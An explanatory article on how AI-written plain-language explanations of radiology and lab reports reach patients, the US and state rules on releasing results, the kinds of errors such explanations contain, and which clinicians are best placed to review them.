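# Clinician Review of AI-Written Explanations of Test Results: Who Should Approve Them, and the Risks of Counselling Without a Specialist

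## How test results reach patients and where AI explanations come in

The results of a scan or blood test come back in a source report, which one clinician writes for another. Patients in many countries can now read this report on a patient portal, a website or app where they see their records and message their care team, and many do so before anyone has talked to them about it. Hospitals have begun to produce plain-language explanations of source reports with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to instructions. Some patients do the same with public chatbots. An explanation can be far easier to read than the source report and still be wrong, and a patient reading alone has little way to tell. The usual safeguard is a reviewer, a clinician who checks the explanation and approves, edits or rejects it.

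### Why patients often read the result first

Radiologists write reports for the clinician who requested the scan, using terms they both know. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out that such reports are badly suited to the patients who now read them, since about 40% of UK adults struggle with health information and the average reading age is around nine years.

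In the United States, the change came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that forbids "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. The regulations under it have applied since April 2021. Before then, hospitals often held sensitive results until a clinician had looked at them. A federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), interprets the rule. According to ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2021), a provider is probably interfering with access if its policy delays laboratory results "for any period of time" so that the ordering clinician can read them or break the news in person. The ordering clinician is the doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant who requested the test and must act on it. The rule has an exception for preventing harm, but ONC says this does not cover blanket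 delays, because it applies only to practices no broader than necessary to reduce a risk.

ONC does not require anyone to publish results until a patient asks for them, so the common description of this as a duty to release everything at once is slightly overstated. But ONC also regards it as a likely interference if a patient logs in and cannot see a result that the hospital already holds, so many hospitals release results as they become available. Under ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2022), a hospital may wait when an individual patient asks it to, but this permission rests on guidance alone. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed in 2024 to write patients' preferences into the regulation, then withdrew the proposal in December 2025. The law firm Reed Smith argues in *The rise and withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception* that this leaves providers relying on advice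 without the force of law.

The rule still stood in late 2026. ONC published a deregulatory package on 28 October but left the information blocking regulations unchanged, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Enforcement is harder to judge. By July 2026 ONC's portal had logged more than 2,500 complaints, most from patients and most against healthcare providers, yet Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update* (2026) found no provider that the government had publicly penalised. Separately, HHS has cut the time for answering formal requests for copies of records under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from 30 calendar days to 15, according to National Law Review's *HHS Finalizes Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Changes To Speed Patient Access, Support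 Coordinated Care* (2026) gives 18 January 2027 as the effective date.

Several states delay the electronic release of test results that may carry serious news. In the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Laboratory tests* (2022) sets a 72-hour wait, starting when a result is final, before it can appear in the patient's electronic record. The wait applies to pathology and radiology reports with a reasonable likelihood of showing cancer and to tests that could reveal a genetic marker, though the provider can release the result sooner. The Texas Legislature chose the same categories and bars electronic disclosure before the third day. Virginia followed in April 2026, and *Virginia's EHR law* (2026), from the College of American Pathologists (CAP), says the purpose is to give clinicians time to reach the patient first. The Code of Virginia's *Disclosure of laboratory test results* (2026) allows earlier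 release if the patient asks, if the record system cannot hold back one result without delaying others, or if the provider thinks it is better for the patient. Neither Texas nor Virginia punishes a hospital that ignores the hold. California also has a statute, which AMA's *States move to give patients more control over test results* groups with Kentucky's. Its list, as FindLaw reproduces it, includes scans that reveal "a new or recurrent malignancy".

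A hospital that obeys such a law is not blocking information, because the federal definition excludes practices that a law requires. After the 72 hours, the federal rule applies again. The Kentucky, Texas and Virginia holds cover only probable cancer and genetic markers, so a report of a broken vertebra or a clot in the lung will ordinarily reach the portal without delay. This is important for emergency departments, where much of the bad news is unrelated to cancer.

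People disagree about whether delaying the release of test results helps patients. A Colorado bill to hold results for three business days passed the state Senate 29 to 5 (Colorado General Assembly, *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care*, 2026), but a House committee shelved it on 8 May (FastDemocracy, *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Senator Lisa Frizell, had learned from her patient portal at night that her breast cancer had spread to a vertebra. She told colleagues in a speech that she had panicked and gone online for answers (CBS News, *Colorado lawmaker says some news should come from a doctor*). AMGA (2025), an association of medical groups, told federal officials that some patients had misread abnormal but unimportant laboratory values and gone to an emergency department unnecessarily. The American College of Physicians likewise argues in *Updating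 the Information Blocking Rule* (2026) that immediate release solved a technical problem but made unintended harm possible.

These cases and professional opinions cannot show how often the harm occurs. However, a survey's researchers report in The Conversation's *The 21st Century Cures Act requires that patients receive medical results immediately* that patients overwhelmingly want their results immediately, including patients whose results were abnormal. The two kinds of evidence partly address different questions, since someone can prefer to see a result immediately and still need help with it.

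The best national figures on that second point come from *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, by Richwine, Steitz and Everson, which analysed answers from 6,045 US adults who had received test results in the year before a 2024 government survey. About 58% had read results on a portal before hearing from a clinician, and only 28% recalled being offered a choice about it. Of those who read first, 66% said they understood "well" or "very well" what the results showed and meant for their care. That figure was 53% among people least comfortable with digital tools and 77% among the most comfortable. By comparison, 89% of people who had seen a clinician said that clinicians usually or always explain things clearly during a visit. The comparison is loose because the two questions offered different answer choices, and "fairly well" was not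 counted as understanding. Respondents also rated their own understanding, so the 66% would include patients who had confidently misread a report, and the true share who understood may well be lower.

Patients in the UK and the EU also have a legal right to see their records, under the General Data Protection Regulation. UK patients can read radiology reports and other results on the NHS App, the health service's own portal. The right of access does not by itself stop a hospital from having a clinician look at results first, so when patients see them depends more on local practice than it does in the United States.

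The American rule covers information that a hospital already holds and does not require anyone to write a plain-language version. A hospital may therefore withhold an AI explanation until a clinician has approved it, but it may not withhold the source report in the meantime unless a state hold or another exception applies. If the review takes a day, the patient has the technical report for that day without the approved explanation, and can easily ask a public chatbot about it.

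### One scan, from order to patient

For example, a seventy-year-old woman might fall at home and come to an emergency department with back pain. The emergency physician examines her and orders a CT scan of her lower spine, which makes him the ordering clinician. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets images and often never meets the patient, reads the scan and signs a report. It describes a compression fracture of the first lumbar vertebra, with no bone fragment in the spinal canal, and a small nodule on the left adrenal gland. The nodule is an incidental finding, meaning that it is unrelated to the reason for the scan. Once the radiologist signs, the report goes to the physician's screen and, in most American hospitals, to the woman's phone.

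The emergency physician must combine the report with facts the radiologist may not know, such as whether the patient's legs are weak, which drugs she takes and whether anyone is at home to help her. The specialist is the clinician who would treat the condition, in this case a spine surgeon. The surgeon can judge whether this fracture is likely to heal in a brace, how soon the patient may bend or lift, and what would suggest that the bone is collapsing further. In a large hospital the surgeon may come to the bedside, but in a small one at night the surgeon may be available only by phone or not at all. A nurse goes through the discharge papers with the patient and often hears questions she didn't ask the doctor. Her primary care provider sees her some days later and takes over follow-up of the nodule, provided somebody has told him about it.

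Each of these people holds a piece of what the woman needs to know, and the source report contains only the radiologist's piece.

### What the model does with a report

An LLM usually has less information than any of the clinicians in this chain. A person or a program gives it a prompt containing an instruction (say, to rewrite the text for a twelve-year-old and add no advice) and the source report. The model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, adds a likely one to the text and repeats the process until the explanation is complete. The model doesn't have the images or the examination notes unless someone supplies them. Without them, its explanation will also omit any fracture that the radiologist overlooked. If the prompt asks what the result means or what to do next, and the report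 doesn't include the answer, the model fills the gap from patterns in its training text, which describe patients in general and may not hold for this woman.

Across the 38 studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed, patients found the LLM versions of reports easier to understand than the originals, with the average rating rising from 2.16 to 4.04. The rewriting also lowered the reading level of CT reports by about six US school grades. The studies appeared between 2022 and 2025, and 35 of them used OpenAI's GPT models, mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Clinicians rated most of the texts as accurate, but a small share contained clinically significant errors, meaning errors that could change the diagnosis, its apparent severity or what the patient does next. The patient ratings measure how well people feel they understand a report, so it remains unclear whether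 they would act on it correctly.

Hospitals and software companies use LLMs for several jobs, including rewriting reports. These jobs look alike to a patient but differ a great deal for a reviewer.

| Tool | What the LLM works from | What a reviewer would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten report | One source report | Whether the explanation matches the report |
| Drafted comment on a result | A result, sometimes with parts of the record | Whether the comment fits this patient |
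| Drafted reply to a message | The patient's question, with parts of the record | Whether the reply answers the question, and whether the question hides something urgent |
| Discharge instructions | Notes, results and orders from a whole visit | Whether anything important is missing, and whether the plan is right |
| Chatbot that reads the record | Whatever the patient uploads or connects, and each new question | Every answer, as it appears |

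A radiologist can check a rewritten report line by line against the original. Discharge instructions have no single source to check against, and omissions are hard to spot unless the reviewer knows the case. A clinician can't approve a chatbot's answers beforehand, because each answer depends on what the patient asks. CBS News' *AI is taking a large role in health care* describes one such chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which lets patients upload laboratory results or a doctor's notes and ask about them. OpenAI says that the product does not diagnose or treat, and that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. When patients use such a service on their own, their hospital has no part in the conversation and may never learn of it.

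### Reviewing, approving, supervising and counselling

A hospital that promises "a clinician in the loop" could mean any of four different acts, including review and approval. Reviewing means checking an explanation for mistakes against its source and whatever else the reviewer knows about the patient. Approving means deciding that the text may go to this patient and taking responsibility for that decision. One can happen without the other, as when a tired physician approves a text with one click without reviewing it, or a radiologist reviews a text carefully but has no authority to send it.

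Supervision applies to the tool as a whole. A supervisor decides which results the LLM may explain, reads a sample of its output, follows up complaints and switches it off when it performs badly. The supervisor may do all of this well without ever seeing the text that a particular patient receives. Review of the explanations themselves can happen before or after release. In review before release, a clinician must approve each explanation before the patient sees it. In review after release, the patient sees the text first and clinicians check all or some of it later. This may improve the tool for later patients, but it comes too late for someone who has already acted on a mistake.

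Counselling means telling a patient what a result means, what the options are, what to do next and which warning signs need urgent care. It usually takes a conversation, because what the clinician needs to say depends on the patient's answers. The woman with the fracture might mention that she has had trouble passing urine since the fall, which can be a sign of pressure on the nerves and would change the plan. Proofreading the explanation would not have revealed this. She may still go home without counselling even if the explanation was carefully reviewed, a physician approved it and the tool that wrote it was closely supervised.

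The radiologist can confirm the findings, the emergency physician knows how the patient looked that evening, and the surgeon knows how such fractures turn out. Which of them must approve the AI-written explanation before she relies on it, and what does she lose if the surgeon doesn't review it?

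## What goes wrong in an AI-written explanation

Who should review an explanation depends partly on what could be wrong with it. The LLM may repeat mistakes from the source report, or introduce new ones while rewriting it by misstating a finding, leaving one out or adding something of its own. An explanation can also mislead without saying anything false, for instance by spending most of its length on a harmless finding. The examples in this table are invented and all concern the woman with the fractured vertebra.

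| Where the error comes from | Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source report | Wrong finding | The nodule is on her right adrenal gland, but the radiologist wrote "left" and the explanation repeats it |
| Source report | Missing detail | The radiologist didn't mention whether the fracture looks new or old, so the explanation can't tell her |
| Model | False statement | "You have a broken bone in your neck" |
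| Model | Omission | The explanation leaves out the adrenal nodule |
| Model | Addition | "The nodule is about 2 cm wide", although the source report gives no size |
| True but misleading | Wrong emphasis | The explanation has one sentence about the fracture and five about the nodule |
| True but misleading | False reassurance | "Fractures like this are common at your age", which she takes to mean that hers needs no care |
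| True but misleading | Missing urgency | Every finding is correct, but nothing tells her to return at once if her legs become weak |
| True but misleading | Unsupported advice | "Most people recover in about three months and benefit from gentle exercise", which may not hold for her |

### Mistakes that start in the source report

Radiologists often dictate their reports, and the finished text can contain errors that did not come from an LLM. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* attributes these errors to unreliable speech recognition and fatigue from heavy workloads. Typical mistakes include missing words, stray words and mix-ups between left and right. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted such errors into 200 reports. GPT-4 found 82.7% of them and senior radiologists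 found 89.3%. A mistake is easier to find when it contradicts something else in the text. If the radiologist wrote "left" throughout for a nodule on the right, the report is consistent, and someone has to check the images to find the error.

Studies of AI explanations rarely count errors carried over from the source report, because they treat that report as correct and measure departures from it. Erdem, Kirilmaz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, which tested GPT-5 on 100 reports. They did not check the reports against the images, so they would have missed any errors in the originals. A patient is therefore somewhat more likely to read something wrong about her own body than the published error rates for explanations suggest.

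A source report can also be correct but lack what the patient most wants to know. Radiologists don't usually state how long recovery takes or whether the patient may go back to work. Whether the model fills such a gap depends a good deal on the prompt. Erdem and colleagues asked GPT-5 to cover whether the abnormal findings needed treatment, what treatment doctors generally recommend and what the patient should do or avoid, because patients ask chatbots these questions. But the answers depend on symptoms and examination findings that the model wasn't given.

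### Mistakes the model introduces

One way to see what a model loses when it rewrites a report is to change a word in the report and check whether the explanation changes too. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to six LLMs, using 300 CT and MRI reports. In one case, the researchers changed "mild" thickening of the gallbladder wall to "severe", so a faithful explanation should also describe it as severe. A separate model, GPT-5, compared the results.

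GPT-5-mini preserved the facts best of the six models, yet it failed to carry over 23.7% of the changed anatomical terms, 22.3% of the changed words about certainty and 21.2% of the changed descriptors, such as "substantial". It lost only 8.1% of the changed names of diseases and injuries, but it failed to carry over the word "suspicious" in 24 of 46 attempts. A patient will therefore usually be told the right condition, but the explanation is less dependable about where it is, how bad it is and how sure the radiologist was, details that often decide how quickly someone needs to act.

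These percentages come from a stress test and are not ordinary error rates. Some of the substitutions made the reports medically odd, and a model may replace an odd phrase with a more familiar one. GPT-5 may also have missed some changes that the explanations did reflect. The main finding that carries over to ordinary use is that explanations preserve small qualifying words less reliably than diagnoses.

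Paschali and colleagues also counted hallucinations, which they defined broadly as any finding, description or recommendation absent from the text the model had received. After the word changes, GPT-5 found at least one hallucination in 28% to 30% of GPT-5-mini's explanations and in 35% to 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Two radiologists in training also read 105 of GPT-5-mini's explanations. At least two of the three assessors (the two radiologists and GPT-5) found a hallucination in 66 of them. The radiologists often disagreed about what qualified, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the term was defined and who applied the definition.

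Those 66 explanations contained 100 hallucinations. Of these, 45 were unsupported follow-up advice, 15 were added reasoning, and only two involved an invented disease or injury. A reviewer who looks only for invented diagnoses would miss most of them. Reviewers should probably start with any sentence that tells the patient what to do next.

Strict instructions reduce the details a model adds to an explanation but don't eliminate them. Serna, Sohn and Yu, in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Safety of Patient-friendly Complete Radiology Reports*, wrote 20 synthetic reports and gave them to OpenAI's o3-mini with three different prompts. The longest prompt included instructions not to infer anything and to check at the end that all numbers matched the source. The explanation in their published sample still gives the size of an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of the aorta, as "about 50 mm", though the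 findings printed beside it give no size. Unless the number came from the report's closing summary, the model added it. The explanation also omits that the aneurysm had not grown significantly, which would presumably have reassured the patient.

Omissions are a common failing of small models too. Researchers at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid tested six models from four families, each with one to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), much smaller than the models behind public chatbots. They trained and evaluated the models on 50 Spanish reports based on clinical cases, each with three plain-language versions by accessibility experts. According to Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026), all four families left out details that patients need, invented or altered clinical data, and produced incoherent passages. Llama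 3.2 3B had the most balanced results and RigoChat-v2 7B the best quality and readability, but neither was free of these errors. The incoherent passages should worry a reviewer least because they are easy to spot, whereas a missing finding can go unnoticed in a fluent paragraph.

A hospital can avoid some omissions by leaving the source report intact and having the model explain its terms. RadGPT, a Stanford tool built on GPT-4, works this way. In *'RadGPT' may help patients understand radiology reports*, Allegretto writes that one radiologist and four radiologists in training rated 150 of its explanations of single concepts, from 30 reports, at an average of 4.8 out of 5. About 5% of the explanations averaged below 4. The patient still has to work out what the terms mean together. RadGPT also produces questions and answers for each report, and an answer about what happens next can go beyond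 the source, as a rewritten report can.

### True statements that mislead

AI-written explanations can give findings too little or too much emphasis. *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (Sunshine, Honce and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of this. The University of Colorado study used GPT-4 in October 2023 to rewrite 30 reports on brain, neck and spine scans. Four neuroradiologists assessed every explanation, giving 120 responses to each question. In 18% of responses they thought the explanation underplayed a significant finding, and in 12% that it overplayed a minor one, even though the prompt included an instruction to represent severity without downplaying or exaggerating it. They reported missing information in only 5% of responses, and none of them found an invented finding.

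The neuroradiologists commented that some explanations mentioned a blocked artery or a compressed nerve root without conveying that it was serious, while others dwelt on mild sinus disease or kidney cysts. GPT-4 described a vertebral artery, one of the vessels that supply the brain, as "a smaller artery in your neck". It called a brain volume at the 6th percentile "a bit below average", although about 94 in 100 people in the comparison group would have a larger one. Both phrases are literally true, so a reviewer who checks each statement against the source report would approve them. To notice the problem, the reviewer has to know what the finding usually means for a patient.

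Newer models seem to err in the same direction. Erdem and colleagues examined the GPT-5 explanations that had received low marks and identified omitted findings and understated severity. They warn that such errors can falsely reassure a patient even if the rest of the text is accurate. Overstatement is harmful too, because it can frighten people or lead to tests they don't need. But frightened patients will probably call someone, which falsely reassured patients have no reason to do.

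Missing information about urgency is harder to spot, because the source report often omits it too. A radiologist who describes a stable fracture may not list the symptoms that should send the patient back to hospital. An explanation can then match the report in every detail and still lack the warning that matters most for safety. Errors about prognosis and treatment are hard to spot for the same reason. A model can draw on its training for statements about shoulder tears or spinal fractures that are accurate in general but may be wrong for someone with osteoporosis or weakness in one leg. The surgeons in Erdem's study rated each explanation as a whole and did not assess its treatment advice separately, so their favourable ratings are weak evidence that the advice was safe.

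### How often explanations contain errors

The broadest estimate comes from the meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues, which combined 38 studies covering 12,922 rewritten reports. The assessors were 387 lay people and 121 clinicians. Thirteen studies supplied usable counts of errors of any kind, and their combined error rate was 7.2%. Adding up the reports gives a lower rate of 4.5% (353 of 7,774). The meta-analysis rate is higher because the method limits the influence of a few very large studies, and the smaller studies apparently found more errors.

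The rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, or 38 of 4,037 reports. This is the most reassuring number in the literature but one of the weakest, because it comes from only two studies. These appear to be an included study of 1,982 reports and another with three versions of each of 685 reports, since together they add up to exactly 4,037. Both used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022.

The study of 685 spinal MRI reports also shows that the rate of serious errors depends heavily on how they are defined. According to Health Imaging's *Large language models make radiology reports more patient friendly*, just over 1% of the study's explanations contained made-up statements, but 7.4% contained "potentially harmful" wording. If the 0.9% figure does include this study, the study's own researchers would have put the share of worrying texts several times higher.

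*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification of Oncologic CT Reports* (Prucker et al., 2025) found serious errors more often. The trial enrolled 200 adults who were having routine CT scans to check on their cancer in April and May 2025. Half received the standard report, and half received a version simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which a radiologist had to review. Median reading time was two minutes for the simplified version and seven for the standard report. The odds of reporting better comprehension were about 13 times as high with the simplified version, and the odds of finding the report more useful were about five times as high. Patients who received the simplified version also reported much less mental effort.

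An odds ratio of 13 does not mean that patients understood thirteen times as much. The researchers assigned patients to the two groups alternately, which is weaker than random assignment, and did not hide which version a patient had. Some of the patients' enthusiasm may therefore have come from being pleased to get the easier text. The fall in reading time is harder to explain this way, but reading faster does not necessarily mean understanding more.

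Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They rated factual errors as severe in 4% of reports and omissions as severe in also 4%, but none of the additions as severe. Because one report can contain both a severe factual error and a severe omission, between 4% and 8% of the reports had at least one of them. Reports on cancer scans are long and often compare several tumours with earlier images, which may help explain why these rates are so far above 0.9%. In *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*, Yee quotes the researchers as supporting such tools provided experts keep reviewing the output.

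How much newer models have improved is uncertain. In the meta-analysis, clinicians rated GPT-4 an average of 4.77 out of 5 for accuracy and GPT-3.5 only 4.09, which clearly shows some progress. But published error rates for explanations appear to cover no models released after 2025. In February 2026, Erdem and colleagues tested GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. At least one of their three surgeons gave a poor mark to 9 of the 100 explanations for accuracy, 14 for completeness and 14 for the risk of misleading a patient. Some explanations got poor marks on more than one measure.

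No two surgeons gave a low mark to the same explanation on the same question, and one surgeon gave 32 of the 39 low marks. He may have been too strict, or his colleagues may have missed problems he saw. A hospital with only one reviewer per explanation would get quite different results depending on which surgeon did the review.

### Why clinicians can rate a text accurate and still not want to release it

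Clinicians in the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined gave the explanations an average of 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy. Their average ratings were lower for "releasability", meaning whether the text was fit to go to a patient (3.93), and for absence of potential harm (3.79).

These ratings can differ because a clinician judges accuracy by comparing the explanation with the source report, but to decide whether it can be sent, she has to imagine someone reading it alone with nobody to ask. Even if the sentence "the scan shows a mass that is probably cancer" is accurate, most clinicians would want to call the patient first. Alabed and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to worries about errors, oversimplification and the anxiety of patients who read a result without context.

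Harm also depends more on a text's worst sentence than on its average one. In Serna's experiment, average accuracy ratings were between 4.85 and 4.95 out of 5, yet each of the three prompts produced one clinically significant hallucination among the 99 findings. The rating scale's example of such an error is a text that reports "no significant concern" when there is new severe disease. One mistake of this kind barely lowers an average taken over many accurate reports, but it could matter a great deal to the patient who receives it.

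Part of the gap may come from which studies measured each outcome. The accuracy figure draws on 27 studies, while three measured releasability and six measured harm. Average harm ratings across those six ranged from 2.50 to 4.86, and the combined figure has an uncertainty range of about 3.1 to 4.5. Clinicians are probably more reluctant to release these texts than their accuracy ratings suggest, but the size of the difference is not well established.

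### What a readability score measures

Many studies report that explanations became easier to read, usually on the strength of the Flesch-Kincaid grade level. This formula dates from the 1970s and estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A radiologist might write, "There is an acute compression fracture of the first lumbar vertebra without retropulsion." (Retropulsion means that a piece of bone has moved back into the spinal canal.) This sentence has 13 words and 24 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 13 + 11.8 × (24 ÷ 13) − 15.59 = 11.3, which corresponds to the later years of high school.

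An explanation might read, "You have a new break in a bone in your lower back." That sentence has 12 words and 13 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × (13 ÷ 12) − 15.59 = 1.9, which a child of seven or eight should be able to read.

Replacing the first "a" with "no" gives "You have no new break in a bone in your lower back", which still has 12 words and 13 syllables and still scores 1.9. But it is false, and the woman could go home and lift her shopping because of it. Changing "new" to "old" doesn't affect the score either. The rewritten sentence also leaves out the statement about retropulsion, which improves the score because it removes a long word.

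A low grade-level score doesn't guarantee that readers will understand the text. "The node is hot" scores below zero, which rates it as easier than first-grade text. A lay reader would know every word but not understand the sentence, which is cancer-imaging shorthand for a lymph node that has taken up a lot of radioactive tracer, a possible sign of cancer.

Alabed and colleagues add that radiology reports are hard to score with readability formulas, because programs count abbreviations, numbers and unusual punctuation differently. Explanations also tend to be longer than the original reports, since models add definitions and comparisons, and a longer text can tire a patient even if every sentence is simple. *The ethics of simplification*, by Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), warns that pushing the reading level too low may make an explanation less accurate and so compromise a patient's ability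 to give informed consent. Hospitals can use readability scores to find texts that are clearly too difficult, but texts with good scores still need review.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Most studies ask patients whether they understood. The Colorado researchers also asked four patient volunteers to name the main point of each report, then compared the answers with the radiologists'. After reading GPT-4's explanation, the volunteers felt confident that they understood in 98% of their responses, but they named the same main point as the radiologist in 74%. With the original report, they felt confident in 26% and agreed with the radiologist in 60%.

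The explanations helped, but they raised the volunteers' confidence by 72 percentage points and their agreement with the radiologist by only 14. The volunteers had been underconfident with the original reports and became overconfident with the explanations, and in 6% of cases their answers moved further from the radiologist's. Four volunteers are far too few for precise figures. Still, a patient who mistakenly thinks she understands is less likely to ask a question that might expose the misunderstanding.

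Erdem and colleagues found a related pattern among 100 volunteers who each read one GPT-5 explanation. Only 47% said they understood the report's terms and 56% the shoulder condition, but 75% said they knew what to do next. Many were evidently ready to follow advice about a condition they did not fully understand, and the source report supported that advice less than any other part of the explanation. People with lower health literacy reported less understanding on most questions, so the patients who most need an explanation may benefit less from it.

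The cancer trial also relied on patients to judge their own comprehension, as did a 2026 survey on lung cancer screening described in RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*. Alabed and colleagues want future studies to test comprehension directly, for example by having patients answer questions about the report or summarise it. For the woman with the fracture, a useful test would be whether she can say which bone is broken, who will follow up the nodule and which symptoms mean she should return to the hospital that night.

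## Which clinician can catch which error

A reviewer can check a sentence only against what she knows or can look up. Different people know the images, the treatment plan and the patient's current condition, so a hospital's choice of reviewer affects which mistakes are likely to get through.

### The radiologist

The radiologist has studied every image, so she can correct mistakes in the source report as well as those the model introduced. She also knows how worried she was when she wrote "suspicious" or "mild", words of a kind that models often drop. The neuroradiologists in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, for instance, noticed when GPT-4 made a serious finding sound minor.

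The radiologist usually hasn't met the patient, and the scan request may be only a line or two long. She therefore can't tell whether "you can go home" is safe advice or whether gentle exercise suits someone with a weak leg.

Radiologists sometimes advise on treatment and follow-up in their reports, and doctors disagree about whether they should. Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (*How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, 2026) surveyed 1,253 French physicians in 2023 and 2024 about CT and MRI reports. About 66% thought such advice added value and 8% considered it necessary, but 21% thought it lay outside the radiologist's role. Surgeons held that view more often than other physicians (28% against 14%, although these figures do not match the overall 21%). Only 7.4% of the invited physicians replied and most were under 35, so the exact percentages matter less than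 the division of opinion. The advice was also meant for doctors, who could ignore it, whereas a patient who reads "you will need surgery" in an approved explanation lacks a doctor's basis for doubting it.

Review would also take a lot of radiologists' time. A radiologist who signs 60 reports in a day and spends two minutes on each explanation would need two extra hours. Alabed and colleagues think the added work may make review impractical in most radiology departments. They cite the Royal College of Radiologists, which says departments can't cope with large numbers of queries from patients.

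*Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 80% of the AI summaries needed substantial editing to remove speculative or overconfident statements. The editing contributed to median delays of about three to four days before patients received the summaries. However, the trial used Bard, a chatbot that Google has since replaced, and Naidu and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of texts needed professional attention in observational studies. The editing burden probably depends on how strict the reviewer is as well as on the model.

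The radiologist is the best single reviewer for an explanation that only restates the findings, but a poor choice for one that tells the patient what to do.

### The surgeon or other specialist

A specialist knows how doctors treat the condition, how patients usually recover and which missing details matter. *Enhancing Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) Report Comprehension in Spinal Trauma* (Sing, Shah and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for involving one. The researchers collected MRI reports from 20 consecutive patients with a fractured vertebra in the middle or lower back. The patients had come to the emergency department of a level 1 trauma centre, a hospital equipped for the most serious injuries, in 2023 and 2024. The researchers removed names and dates, then gave each report to GPT-4o with the prompt "Explain in layman terms with as much detail as possible." The seven spine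 surgeons who covered emergencies at the hospital marked every explanation as helpful or not, and as accurate or not.

All seven surgeons found 17 of the 20 explanations helpful, and six found the other three helpful. They agreed less about accuracy. All seven called 11 explanations accurate, six called another five accurate, and only four or five called each of the remaining four accurate. The language also stayed difficult, with the average reading level falling only from US grade 11.6 to 10.7, a change that could be due to chance. A surgeon may therefore find an explanation helpful even though many patients would struggle to read it.

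In the four disputed cases, the radiologist's report lacked detail, and surgeons wanted to see the images themselves before deciding whether the explanation was accurate. Radiologists often leave out the state of the posterior ligamentous complex, the ligaments behind the vertebrae that help hold the spine steady. Damage there is an important sign that a fracture is unstable. If the radiologist doesn't mention the ligaments, GPT-4o has nothing to explain, and a nurse or emergency physician who compares the report with the explanation will find that they match. A spine surgeon is much more likely to notice the gap, because she needs to know whether the ligaments are damaged to choose between a brace and an operation.

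Sing and colleagues conclude that the surgeon and every other clinician who makes decisions from the scan should oversee how a hospital uses these explanations. They write that both the radiologist and the spine surgeon would ideally proofread each explanation before release. They also warn of unforeseen risks if patients receive care or counselling without a surgeon's oversight, especially in an emergency department.

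The study only partly supports these recommendations. No patients read the explanations, so it can't show whether anyone misunderstood them or came to harm. No radiologists, emergency physicians or nurses rated them either, so there is no evidence that surgeons spotted problems others would have missed. Sing and colleagues acknowledge that other specialties still need to assess the texts. The study also excluded fractures caused by cancer or infection, where false reassurance could be especially dangerous.

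Another difficulty is how far the surgeons agreed with one another. Sing and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80, which would be high. Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

From the published counts, two surgeons picked at random would agree about 81% to 83% of the time. This is a range because the counts don't separate explanations with four supporters from those with five. But the surgeons chose "accurate" in about nine of every ten ratings, so they would agree 79% to 83% of the time by chance. Fleiss's kappa, a standard version of kappa for more than two raters, is therefore between 0.01 and 0.13. The reported kappa of 0.80 looks more like the raw agreement. Sing and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.90 between the surgeons' consensus and GPT-4o, which is hard to interpret because GPT-4o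 didn't rate anything.

When almost every rating is favourable, kappa can be very low even though the raters mostly agree, so a kappa near zero doesn't mean that the surgeons were careless. Erdem and colleagues had this problem with their three surgeons and published two statistics for the same ratings. Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to the problem, ranged from 0.93 to 0.98, while Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.02 to 0.05. The high AC2 values show that surgeons usually approve these texts. But a hospital choosing a reviewer needs to know whether two surgeons would object to the same text, and neither study gives much reason to think they would.

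Surgeons are also less suited to checking findings outside their field. Eight of the 20 reports in the spinal study mentioned incidental findings, including kidney cysts, benign growths in the vertebrae and a thickened oesophagus. GPT-4o described all of them as probably harmless and recommended follow-up, which Sing and colleagues considered appropriate. But spine surgeons are not the obvious people to judge a thickened oesophagus, which can result from acid reflux or, less often, cancer. Sing and colleagues also noted that the explanations often recommended a specialist when the patient should have seen a primary care provider first.

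Some surgeons also don't read radiology reports. In the French survey, between 28% and 34% of surgeons said they looked only at the images (the text and the tables give different figures), compared with 5% or 6% of other physicians. This may work well for planning an operation, but a surgeon who skips the report can't tell whether the explanation matches it. Spine surgeons also disagree about treatment. Sing and colleagues note that management of these fractures depends heavily on the individual surgeon's experience, so one surgeon could approve a plan that the treating surgeon rejects.

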